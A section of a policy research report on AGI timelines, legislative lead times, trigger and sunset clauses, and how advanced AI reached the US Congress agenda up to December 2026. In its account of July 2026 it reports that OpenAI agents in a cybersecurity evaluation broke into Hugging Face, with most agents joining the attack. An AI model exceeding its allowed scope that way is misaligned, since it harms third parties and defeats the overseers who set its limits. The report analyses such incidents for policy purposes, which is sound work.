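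The bill Hochul first signed would have taken effect after 90 days, around 19 March 2026. The amendment moved the date to 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March, about a week after the original date had passed. The amendment also aligned the law with one in California, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California's law took effect in January 2026, only three months after its governor signed it, so the nine-month delay in New York matters less because many of the same companies already had similar duties.

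The lead time of Illinois's SB 315 is hard to measure because sources conflict on whether the January 2025 bill was originally about AI. One entry in Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* describes it as an amendment to a law on predatory loans, while another entry calls it an AI bill from the start. State legislators often put new text into an old bill, which would explain the conflict. The Senate's vote on 21 May 2026 came seven months before the first duties begin and 19 months before audits are required. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives January 2028 as the start of the audit requirement, and the Daily Herald reports that legislators moved a starting date from 2027 to 2028 while amending the bill.

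Congress passed the two emergency laws much faster because a disaster had already happened. It approved the PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, drawing partly on powers that officials had wanted for years. In 2008 it gave the Treasury up to $700 billion to stabilise the banks, after the House had rejected a first version. Both laws mainly gave power or money to existing agencies. A law that required AI developers to pass safety tests could also go through Congress in days, but it would do little until somebody designed the tests and hired people to run them. An emergency law also needs a visible emergency, and a company might build AGI without anyone outside it knowing.

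### The chance that AGI comes first

A simple model shows what these lead times would mean under different timelines. Let *h* be the chance that AGI arrives in any given year if it has not arrived already, and suppose that *h* stays constant. The chance that AGI has not arrived after *L* years is (1 − *h*)^*L*. For a law that takes *L* years,

P(AGI arrives before the law takes effect) = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*L*

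| Lead time | *h* = 20% a year (median wait about 3 years) | *h* = 3% a year (median wait about 23 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year 10 months, like the RAISE Act | 34% | 5% |
| 3 years | 49% | 9% |
| 4 years 3 months, like the EU's duties for general-purpose models | 61% | 12% |
| 5 years | 67% | 14% |

Both values of *h* are illustrative, though the median arrival dates they imply are roughly as far apart as the short and long timelines in current forecasts. If legislators wait two years before starting on a law that takes three years, the chance that AGI comes first rises by about 18 percentage points at *h* = 20% and about 5 points at *h* = 3%.

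Once *h* is very high, however, delay adds less to the risk that a law comes too late. At *h* = 60%, a three-year law would already be late with 94% probability, and two more years would raise this to 99%, again an increase of about 5 points. A legislator who thinks AGI is almost certain within two years therefore has little reason to hurry an ordinary three-year bill and much more reason to look for something faster, such as an existing legal power or an agreement with the companies. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of the preparations they recommend might not be ready under the shortest credible timelines, and suggest giving priority to those that governments can carry out quickly.

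The model leaves out several things. Forecasters do not expect AGI to be equally likely to arrive every year, and many concentrate their probability on a particular period. AGI may also arrive gradually, in which case a law that came into force halfway through could still do a lot of good. Companies often start to comply before a law binds them. Legislators can amend a law after passing it, so they do not have to get every detail right the first time. The model also assumes that all laws that arrive on time are equally useful, but a badly written one might achieve nothing.

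### The case for waiting

The EU AI Act illustrates why a legislator might prefer to wait. The Commission designed it around particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, and had to deal with general-purpose models after publishing its proposal. In the European study *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025), one expert said that the original approach could not handle such models well and that the final version dealt with them somewhat separately. If the EU had started in 2023, it could have written the law with chatbots in mind.

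But starting early also helped. The bill was already moving through the EU's institutions when ChatGPT appeared, so legislators could add duties for general-purpose models to it. Those duties took effect less than three years after ChatGPT's release. A new proposal might have taken much longer, since the Act took more than three years just to adopt.

Sarma and colleagues describe the drawbacks of regulating too soon. Compliance can be easier for large companies than for start-ups, rules can discourage developers from releasing models openly, and broad restrictions can hinder people who use AI to defend against cyberattacks. Regulation can also stop people from starting research projects, and nobody can count the projects lost this way. These drawbacks are easy to underestimate beside a vivid catastrophe. Sarma and colleagues also warn that if a small chance of disaster justifies one precaution,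 people can use the same reasoning to justify almost any amount of precaution.

The arrival model gives a rough test of whether waiting is worthwhile. If a law has no value when it comes too late, a law that starts two years later must be at least 1 ÷ (1 − *h*)² times as effective as the earlier one to justify the delay. That means only 6% more effective at *h* = 3%, which two years of research could easily achieve, but 56% more effective at *h* = 20%. The calculation overstates the case for waiting if legislators can pass the early law and improve it later. But when the EU and New York amended their laws in 2026, they also postponed duties, so a supporter of strict rules cannot assume that amendments will make a law stronger.

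Waiting can also make a technology harder to regulate. People cannot easily foresee what a technology will do until it is in wide use, but by then companies and customers depend on it and will resist change. This is called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it around 1980 in a book on the social control of technology. One of the European experts worried that if regulators waited, the AI market could settle into an unsafe state that would be even harder to change.

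The International AI Safety Report describes a related "evidence dilemma". AI can improve so quickly that governments have to decide before there is much scientific evidence about a risk. Early measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, while waiting for better evidence may leave too little time to respond. This dilemma would arise even for a model that nobody outside its developer had used, whereas the Collingridge dilemma is mostly about how hard it is to change a technology that people already depend on.

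Neither dilemma shows that governments should always act early. A government can try to get evidence sooner, for example by paying for independent tests. Sarma and colleagues recommend such investments whether AGI is near or far, but they think strict near-term safety requirements make sense mainly if AGI is near.

### Laws that need no agreed date

Legislators who disagree about timelines can still agree on a law that adjusts to what happens. Such a law can include a trigger clause, which imposes duties only after a specified event, such as AI reaching a stated capability or a developer using a stated amount of computing power. A legislator who thinks AGI is a century away can accept strict duties that begin with AGI, because they should impose no burden until then. The same legislator may reasonably worry that ordinary software will set off the trigger.

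The RAISE Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 basic calculations. Developers can estimate this figure before training starts, which makes it a convenient legal test, but it is a poor measure of danger. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. After three years, developers could match a model just above the threshold using about 4 × 10^24 calculations, and the law would not cover the new model. The bill as introduced also covered smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs, but the final definition omits them.

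A capability trigger is closer to what legislators care about but harder to measure. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments rethink their plans if, for example, AI can by itself complete software projects that take several weeks, or automates more than half of AI research. Companies are best placed to measure the second, but they may be reluctant to share the result because it could help competitors or lead to new rules.

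Sarma and colleagues also advise against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. They point out that AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests meant to last for years without any dramatic change in policy. This is good evidence that governments do not respond to milestones on their own, but weaker evidence against trigger clauses, because no law required anyone to act when AI reached those milestones. Their stronger objection is that the right threshold is difficult to specify in advance, and people will dispute its meaning when AI reaches it.

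The EU recently considered a trigger based on an event. Foxxe Labs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027* describes how the Commission's draft of the Digital Omnibus made the start of the high-risk duties depend on whether standards and other support were available. The draft also set the latest dates on which the duties could start. According to ICTRecht, the Council and Parliament wanted fixed dates instead and chose those latest dates. This gave companies certainty, but the EU could no longer start earlier if the standards were ready. A trigger also gives power to whoever controls the event, so a slow standards committee could have delayed a law that elected legislators had passed.

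Reporting duties can start immediately and help governments learn whether AGI is getting closer. Under the RAISE Act, developers will have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers will also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries could alert officials to a dangerous model that a developer has not released.

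The value of such reports depends on how the law defines an incident. In the final RAISE Act, a developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, although a model that seriously deceives its developer can count without injuring anyone. The earlier bill would have covered a model that acted without a user's request, if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Some serious near misses may therefore go unreported. The state office will publish yearly summaries only from January 2028, and somebody still has to act on the reports. The office can adopt further reporting requirements without a new law, which should make some of these gaps easier to close.

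Standby powers let officials act without waiting for legislators. The FRONTIER Act would create one by letting the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model. In 2023 President Biden used an existing power, under the Defense Production Act of 1950, to make companies report on training runs above 10^26 calculations without a vote in Congress. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, which shows how much such a power depends on who holds it.

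A president could also abuse a standby power, perhaps by suspending a rival's product. Congress might struggle to take the power back, because the president could veto the bill. Legislators can reduce the risk of abuse by requiring a written finding, letting companies appeal to a court, or making suspensions expire after a fixed period unless Congress extends them.

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. This limits the damage if the law rests on a forecast that proves wrong. In the arrival model, suppose a law takes two years to begin and expires five years later:

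| When AGI arrives | *h* = 20% | *h* = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Before the law begins | 36% | 6% |
| While it is in force | 43% | 13% |
| After it expires | 21% | 81% |

If timelines are long, a law with a sunset clause will probably expire before AGI arrives, so its supporters have to win the argument again every few years. Opponents can try to wait for the expiry date. A sunset clause also does not guarantee a real review. Congress set many of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers to expire in 2005, then made most of them permanent in 2006.

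### What European experts thought would keep a law useful

Ojanen and colleagues asked experts what would help the AI Act cope with rapid change. They used a policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds designed to bring out disagreements about policy, whereas a traditional Delphi seeks consensus. They invited 203 people in April 2024, and 29 responded. Of these, 22 answered the first round, 19 the second and 12 both. Most respondents worked in universities, think tanks or EU institutions.

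In the first round, 81% thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, leaving gaps in regulation. While 76% thought it would be undesirable for EU regulation to drive innovation abroad, only 19% thought this likely. About half wanted governments to severely restrict increasingly capable models for safety reasons within the next few years. Only 9%, or two people, expected this to happen.

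In the second round, 18 experts rated from 1 to 5 how important each of six features was for keeping the Act flexible and up to date. Each feature's score was the sum of its ratings, out of a possible 90.

| Feature | Total score |
|---|---|
| Enough resources for the EU's AI Office and national authorities to enforce the Act | 80 |
| Updates through rules that the Commission can adopt under the Act | 71 |
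| A definition of AI that does not depend on a particular technology | 65 |
| An approach based on the level of risk | 65 |
| Technical standards developed with industry | 64 |
| Supervised spaces where companies can test AI (regulatory sandboxes) | 61 |

Two thirds of the experts (12 people) rated enforcement resources very important. This finding is useful for legislators who disagree about when AGI will arrive, because they can hire and train regulators without first agreeing on a date. The second feature, which resembles a standby power, lets the Commission update parts of the Act without taking a whole new law through Parliament and the Council. One expert pointed out that such updates have been slow.

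The scores are opinions and do not show that better-funded regulators keep laws up to date. The panel was small and included very few people from industry, which may help explain why 80% rejected continued reliance on self-regulation. The experts answered before the advances of 2025 and 2026. One disputed the premise that law always lags behind technology, arguing that regulation sets the values new technologies have to meet. That may be true of a broad duty not to discriminate, but it is less convincing for a safety test that has to detect a new capability.

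The EU's later decision to postpone the high-risk duties gives the panel's conclusion some support. The duties were already in the Act, but the standards companies needed to comply with them were not ready. More staff might have helped, though the EU was also under pressure to make its companies more competitive. Ojanen and colleagues argue that a law's durability depends largely on whether politicians remain committed to it, which no drafting technique can guarantee.

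### The cost of a missed forecast

If advocates name a year for AGI to persuade legislators to act, and AGI does not arrive by then, legislators may ignore the next warning. Research on tornadoes gives some idea of whether people respond to false alarms this way. About three quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of recent warnings had been false. A typical increase in this false-alarm rate (one standard deviation) went with 12% to 29% more deaths. People who had received many false warnings may have been slower to take shelter.

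Later research is less clear. In a 2019 study, JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found that the false-alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether they said they took shelter. Most respondents overestimated how accurate warnings were. But surveys may miss what people do in a real emergency.

Forecasts of AGI also differ from tornado warnings in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller. Taking shelter for half an hour disrupts residents' lives very little, whereas a law can cost companies a great deal of money for years. Residents also hear many warnings from the same weather service, so they can learn how reliable it is. A legislator hears about AGI from many forecasters, and might blame all of them for one person's mistake or fail to notice who had been right.

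The reaction to GPT-5 shows how opponents of regulation can use a disappointing model release. Many users had expected more from the model, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, then wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was now effectively proven wrong. David Sacks, President Trump's chief adviser on AI at the time, argued that predictions of a rapid take-off to superintelligence had not come true.

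A single model could not prove this. Most short timelines put AGI some years after August 2025, so its absence that month was consistent with them. GPT-5's release could reasonably lower someone's confidence in rapid progress, but only as one piece of evidence among many. The advisers had a better case against anyone who had promised that GPT-5 would be AGI. Their position also looks weaker now, because Todd found that forecasters have more often underestimated progress than overestimated it. There is no good evidence that the disappointment changed the administration's policy, which already favoured light regulation before GPT-5 came out.

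Under the arrival model, a year without AGI should change a legislator's mind only slowly. Suppose the legislator gives equal credence to a forecaster who puts the yearly chance of AGI at 20% and one who puts it at 3%. A year without AGI has an 80% chance of happening if the first is right and a 97% chance if the second is. After one such year, the legislator's credence in the first forecaster should fall from 50% to 45%, and after three years to 36%. But a single year without AGI would refute a forecast that it was certain to arrive within that year.

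AI 2027 has a year in its title, so that date can stay attached to the forecast even after its creators change their minds. Sarma and colleagues report that by late 2025 its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his own estimate from about 2027 to about 2030. In November 2026, his team moved its forecasts to earlier dates. A legislator who had treated the first revision as a failed prediction and dismissed the group would have had to reconsider within about a year.

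Sarma and colleagues rightly regard such revisions as healthy, because forecasters should respond to evidence. But legislators may find it hard to tell a revision based on evidence from one made to avoid being wrong. Forecasters can make the difference clearer by saying in advance what would change their estimates and by keeping their old forecasts public.

### Whether advocates should name a date

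Sarma and colleagues also write that the difference between AGI in 2027 and in 2030 has limited operational consequence. That may be true for a government deciding whether to prepare at all, but the difference matters a great deal for legislation. A bill introduced in January 2027 that took as long as the RAISE Act would take effect around November 2028, too late for AGI in 2027 but more than a year early for AGI in 2030. Legislators who never hear a date cannot tell whether to write an ordinary bill or look for a quicker tool.

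Advocates do not need a date for every proposal. The case for hiring people who can test AI is much the same whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2045, so an advocate who attaches a predicted year to it takes on a risk for little benefit. A shorter timeline does not seem to win over the public either, since a forecast about jobs hardly changed Americans' views on policy in Menon and Zhang's experiment. Legislators might respond differently, but nobody has run the same test on them.

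Governments can wait for signs of unemployment before they pay workers extra benefits, but Sarma and colleagues point out that the systems for retraining and paying workers can take years to build. If AI replaced many office workers within a few months, a government that had waited for unemployment figures would have no time to build these systems. Their advocates therefore have good reason to talk about timing, even if they don't expect AGI soon.

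When the timing matters, an advocate can compare the forecast with the law's lead time instead of giving a single year. They might say, "This bill would take about two years to bind anyone, and I think there is a one-in-three chance that AGI comes first." Others can challenge this estimate, and it remains defensible if AGI has not arrived two years later. The advocate should also define AGI and explain where the one-in-three comes from. A legislator who thinks the chance is one in twenty can then say which assumption they reject, and might still support the bill if it would cost little.

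Advocates who privately expect AGI by 2028 may want to leave that forecast out because they fear sounding extreme. Omitting it protects them if the forecast turns out to be wrong, but legislators may trust them less if they later learn what the advocates believed. Legislators also lose information that would help them judge how quickly the bill has to work. Advocates can follow García Martínez's advice to use plain words and still give a probability, since "one chance in three" is as easy to repeat as "soon".

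## How advanced AI gets on to the legislative agenda

Legislators have to take up a subject before they can vote on it, however well advocates present a forecast. Political scientists have several theories about why some problems get serious attention while others wait for decades. Most of the evidence for these theories comes from fields such as health, transport and pollution, where people were already suffering harm. AGI is a harder case because people have forecast the danger but not yet seen it.

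### Kingdon's three streams

The political scientist John Kingdon set out the most widely used theory in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after years of interviewing people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He rejected the idea that officials notice a problem, look for solutions and then choose one. He thought that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately, like three streams, and that a law becomes likely only when somebody brings them together:

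1. A condition that people had put up with comes to look like a problem that government should solve. Statistics can cause this, as can a crisis or complaints about an existing programme.
2. Specialists work on proposals, often years before any legislator asks for one. Most of their ideas disappear. The survivors tend to be workable, affordable and compatible with the values of the people who would have to vote for them.
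3. Elections, interest groups and the public mood change what politicians are willing to do, often for reasons unrelated to the problem.
4. An advocate, whom Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur, joins a proposal to the problem at a moment when the politics are favourable. This brief opportunity is the policy window.
5. The window closes. The Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows* lists the usual reasons: the problem seems to have gone away, the crisis passes, an important person leaves, or no single proposal emerges.

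One of Kingdon's own examples is health maintenance organisations, private plans that provide medical care for a fixed fee. *Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media* (2026) recounts that Congress had worried about health care for years, but none of the available solutions seemed to fit. In the early 1970s the head of a policy group proposed competing private plans, and this time the problem, the proposal and the politics matched.

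The theory explains how a problem can be well known for years without producing a law. Cairney and Zahariadis (2013), in *Multiple streams analysis*, write that attention to a new problem can shift dramatically, but policy may change dramatically only when policymakers are willing and able to solve the problem.

On Kingdon's theory, a forecast of AGI is not enough to get a law passed, and it helps most if a bill is ready and politicians are willing to pass it. As an invented example, suppose that in a given year there is a 50% chance that Congress treats AI as urgent, a 40% chance that supporters of a law agree on one bill, and a 20% chance that the political climate would let it pass. If these were independent, the chance of all three would be 4% (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2). A forecast that made urgency certain would raise that chance only to 8%. In reality the streams are partly connected, since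 alarm can also push supporters to compromise.

### Accidents, sudden change and fading interest

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws attention to a problem. In *Multiple Streams, Focusing Events, and the Policy Process*, Birkland recalls adapting Kingdon's idea to major accidents and natural disasters, and acknowledges shortcomings in that research. He defines these events as sudden, uncommon, usually harmful and limited to a particular place. One example is the wreck of the tanker *Exxon Valdez* off Alaska in March 1989. Congress had argued over oil-spill bills for more than a decade before the spill, and the president signed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after it.

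A forecast gives legislators no site or victims to visit. If Birkland is right, we can expect Congress to do little about AGI until there is an accident or a near miss, and then to turn to proposals already in circulation.

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain why most policies barely change for years and then change a great deal at once. Legislators can follow only a few subjects closely, so they leave each of the others to a small group of committees, agencies and companies with a shared view of it. That group can ignore a lot of bad news. But if opponents manage to present the subject differently, or take it to a different committee, attention can rise suddenly and policy can change quickly. Baumgartner and Jones called this pattern punctuated equilibrium. Their theory implies that better and better forecasts of AGI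 might have no visible effect for years and then contribute to a sudden change that could go too far, though it doesn't predict when that would happen.

In a 1972 article about environmental policy, the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which the public discovers a problem with alarm, expects a quick solution, realises what it would have to give up to get one, and gradually loses interest. Some of the agencies and programmes that governments set up in the meantime survive. Public concern about AGI looks vulnerable to this cycle, because people alarmed by a forecast will see the burdens of regulation long before they see the danger. If Downs is right, advocates should try to use a short period of alarm to set up a lasting institution.

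### What officials noticed before ChatGPT

Daniel Schiff, who co-authored the email experiment on state legislators, applied Kingdon's theory to American AI policy in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (2023). He examined 63 documents, most from the executive branch, that the federal government published or collected between 2016 and 2020. He labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions, events and statistics they mentioned.

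He called an event "traditional" if it concerned matters such as economic growth, military rivalry or technical progress, and "transformative" if it was a protest, a scandal or a disaster. About 96% of the focusing events were traditional. Forty documents mentioned at least one traditional event, but only ten mentioned a transformative one. The press had nevertheless covered wrongful arrests, biased hiring software and crashes of self-driving cars. The most common "problem" in the documents was how to realise AI's benefits.

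Ethics appeared in 57 of the 63 documents but was the dominant theme in only 12, compared with 40 for innovation. Drawing on Kingdon's theory, Schiff suggests this was because some of the larger reforms went beyond what American policymakers found acceptable, and some ethical aims had no workable solution attached. In 2019 the Commerce Department and its standards institute wrote that stakeholders agreed on the importance of ethics in AI standards but that "it is not clear how that should be done". A law requiring developers to prove an AGI safe would face the same difficulty, because there is no accepted test for safety.

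The study barely covers timelines, but Schiff notes that Stephen Hawking's and Elon Musk's widely reported warnings hardly appeared in the documents. This suggests that famous people's fears alone did little to influence the executive branch. The 96% is weaker evidence about focusing events in Birkland's sense. Schiff used a much broader definition, under which an AI's success at a game could count as an event, so the figure mostly shows which developments officials chose to write about. He also did all the labelling himself, and the documents end two years before ChatGPT and exclude hearings, lobbying and private meetings.

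### Congress from the 2023 forums to the Hugging Face attack

ChatGPT brought AI to Congress's attention within months of its release. Sam Altman and Gary Marcus testified at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, where senators and witnesses discussed new federal agencies, licences for developers and compulsory audits, according to R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025). Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues from both parties organised nine "Insight Forums" with more than 150 experts.

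A year after the hearing, the group published a roadmap. *How Washington Missed the Boat on AI Regulation* (2024) complains that the roadmap's main specific proposal was to spend $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defence, while it left the writing of rules to unnamed "relevant committees". The roadmap itself, published by Schumer's Senate office, does go into detail about research priorities and which science programmes Congress should fund. Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI report meets mostly disappointment, condemnation* reports that civil society groups were almost uniformly negative, and that even some forum participants criticised it.

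Kingdon's theory explains this fairly well. Senators thought there was a problem and a powerful leader wanted to act, but they had no agreed proposal, and a year of forums did not produce one. The next year fits Downs's theory. By mid-2025, R Street Institute found that Congress had become less fearful of AI, was paying somewhat more attention to its benefits and was fighting over state laws, although worries about misuse persisted. The institute favours light regulation and may have welcomed this change, but the debate over a moratorium on state AI laws supports its description.

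Forecasts were unusually prominent in 2025. The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 in April, and Jack Clark told a House committee in June that he expected advanced AI soon. In September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill for federal testing of advanced AI. But congressional leaders did not make the danger from AI a priority, and no surge of proposals followed. The forecasts seem to have influenced individual legislators without putting AGI on the agenda.

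In April 2026, the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview gave legislators a demonstration to consider as well as predictions. But the House roundtable that month was an informal discussion, with no bill under consideration.

In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. The attack was sudden, rare and harmful, so it met most of Birkland's definition. But the damage was inside a company's computers, so most voters would not have noticed it. In early August the Trump administration introduced a voluntary security review for new models, as The Straits Times notes. House Democrats discussed a special committee on AI around the start of September. The larger reaction in Congress came about eight weeks after the attack.

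### September 2026

That reaction started the day after a researcher resigned:

- **8 September.** Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and the AI industry.
- **9 September.** Anna Paulina Luna called for a special session of Congress. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, proposed a federal AI agency. Hawley told OpenAI that his subcommittee was investigating the Hugging Face attack, and Blumenthal asked the company for information about it.
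- **12 September.** Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging companies to slow down. Altman and Musk said within hours that they agreed.
- **14 September.** Congress returned from its recess. Schumer, by now the minority leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on advanced AI. The House had four working days left before its members went home to campaign.
- **15 September.** Republican senators met for their weekly policy lunch. Several of them said afterwards that the group had not discussed AI regulation in depth.
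- **16 September.** John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass his bill for an AI "kill switch" by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can stop. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected.

*Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in the Hindustan Times, describes dozens of legislators promoting proposals after years of limited action. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate commerce committee, called the danger "scary stuff". Chris Lehane of OpenAI wrote on 9 September that "the AI policy window is open, for now". A week later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged the window before the midterms "essentially shut".

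The policy window had probably never opened by Kingdon's definition, because legislators saw a problem but had no shared proposal. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, focused on nuclear and biological threats, Kennedy on the ability to shut a system down, and Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, on an agreement with China. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no bill with a critical mass of support. Klobuchar's bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, had no published text.

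DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain that Kingdon designed his framework for situations in which people can think about the same problem in more than one way. A legislator could treat the Hugging Face attack, for example, as a crime, a failure of corporate security or an early sign that people were losing control of AI, and each reading required a different law.

The politics were also unfavourable. President Trump called the alarm a "hoax", and Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, did not expect any solution to get a vote in the time left. Kennedy himself told Everett and Gold that an AI bill would be impossible before the midterms, and probably in the weeks after too.

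Paul could block the bill alone, so his objection is weak evidence of what other senators think. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he worried that the rule was open-ended and might cover medical software, and that he offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead. Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay. The forums of 2023 gave him good reason to fear this, but because he refused, he got neither the law nor the committee.

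The House then went home to campaign without passing an AI safety law. At the end of September, the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump that called for internal and external auditors. An agreement like this can make legislation less likely, because reluctant legislators can say that the companies are already dealing with the problem.

### What Coxon wrote

Several news reports shortened Coxon's best-known sentence in a way that changed its meaning. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...", and Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* prints the sentence in full. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* opens with only the end of it, as if it were Coxon's own claim, and gives the whole sentence several paragraphs later.

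In the full sentence, Coxon reports what other people think. He gives no probability and does not say when AGI will arrive. In the same series of posts, he also wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", so by his own account, not everyone who builds AI is afraid in the way his sentence suggests.

Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put his own probability that AI could kill everyone at more than 10% "within the next decade". That period ends in 2036, whereas Coxon's "the end of the decade" is about 2030. A legislator who heard that "Anthropic researchers see a 10% chance of extinction by 2030" would have heard the two forecasts combined into a claim that neither man made.

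Coxon gave his own date in later interviews. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes him as saying that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". He told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction. He feared systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them.

These distinctions do not seem to have mattered much in Congress. None of the legislators quoted in that week's reports repeated a date. Coxon's background probably mattered more than his wording. He had worked at both companies, and he told Axios that he left Anthropic before any of his shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising its value. Cruz and the White House adviser David Sacks shared posts asking whether he had coordinated with campaign groups, but Coxon said the decision was his own.

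### The midterms and the position in December

The midterms changed the politics far more than the warnings had. By 3 December Democrats had won 260 of the 435 House seats, with two Louisiana runoffs due on 12 December, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. They will also control 56 of the 100 Senate seats. NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026) gives the national House vote as 56% to 42%.

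The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) attributes the result to anger over prices and the war with Iran, and to concern about corruption. Voters can change who controls Congress for one set of reasons and so alter the prospects of a bill on another subject, which is what Kingdon meant by separate streams.

From 3 January 2027, Democrats will decide which bills reach the House floor. Hakeem Jeffries, their nominee for Speaker, has promised to make AI a priority. But their plan for the first 100 days concentrates on living costs, health care and oversight of the administration, and these will compete with AI for time.

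They will also need Republican votes. The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026) notes that a bill will need at least four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Before the election, Trump said he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, but he later suggested he might cooperate on health care. If every member voted, Democrats would need 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto.

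Lau and colleagues describe an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that more than two dozen House members from both parties formed in November. The caucus plans to help write bills. It also plans to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions, by asking contacts in industry and intelligence what happened and informing Congress. If this works, news of the next incident might reach legislators in days rather than weeks. A caucus can also survive a drop in public interest, which on Downs's account is a reason to form one.

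To protect their authority over AI, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against the proposal for a House select committee. Baumgartner and Jones would expect this, since people who control a subject rarely want to give it up. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Schumer as leader over Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI.

Export controls on chips moved faster. In the weeks after late October, legislators were circulating revised versions of several existing chip bills to attach to the annual defence bill.

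This fits Kingdon's and Birkland's accounts much better than the September alarm does. The scandal was easy to understand, the bills already existed, both parties distrusted China, and the proposal could be added to the defence bill. None of it required anyone to believe a forecast of AGI. The scandal also took up attention that legislators might have given to other AI bills, though it may have made them more willing to regulate the industry as a whole.

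AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that, as of 4 December, legislators were circulating several bills and drafts, some bipartisan, but had no clear consensus on which ideas could become law. They had not agreed whether federal rules should replace state rules or whether the Senate needed a new committee. Nat Purser, who works for a group that wants compulsory audits, saw "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress". She has a stake in that outcome, but she based her view on the pressure Congress faces from several states that have begun to pass AI laws aggressively.

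Interest had therefore lasted three months after Coxon's resignation, which is too short to test Downs's cycle. Alarm returned in 2026 after a quieter 2025, which fits a simple version of the cycle somewhat poorly, although Downs allowed that old problems could occasionally recapture attention.

### Forecasts, incidents and insiders

The record since 2023 gives some clues about what moved legislators.

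| Period | What was new | Response in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 to May 2024 | ChatGPT, followed by warnings from scientists and heads of companies | Hearings, nine forums and a roadmap without rules |
| 2025 | Forecasts with dates, such as AI 2027 and Clark's testimony | A hearing and a few bills, alongside efforts to block state laws |
| April 2026 | A model that its developer would not release widely | A roundtable |
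| July to early September 2026 | The Hugging Face attack | Early talks about a select committee |
| 8 to 16 September 2026 | Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay | Dozens of legislators promoting proposals, an investigation and an attempt to pass a bill |

Forecasts alone seem to have had the least effect. The attack may also have had little effect by itself, but the response to Coxon was almost immediate. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted in the Wall Street Journal report, thought this was because most politicians had never heard from a researcher before. That can't be literally true of the Senate, whose members heard from many researchers in 2023, but few of those researchers had just left a leading company.

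The insiders' warnings probably determined when Congress reacted, and the attack probably influenced what legislators asked for. Kill switches, testing and incident reports are all responses to AI that escapes control. Coxon was afraid of systems that did not exist yet, so legislators also encountered a forecast, as part of a warning from someone they found credible.

The order of events can't prove this, because legislators might have reacted to the attack when they returned from recess on 14 September even if Coxon had kept his job. METR had published its findings about the attack less than two weeks before he resigned. House Democrats had also begun talks about a select committee before his posts, and an election eight weeks away gave members of both parties a reason to be seen acting.

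The causes were not independent either. Coxon called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot, and it may have contributed to his decision to speak. Without the attack, he might not have resigned, or nobody in Congress might have noticed. Legislators also entered each period in the table with what they had learned in the earlier ones. By September they had heard three years of warnings, and a similar resignation in 2023 might have had much less effect.

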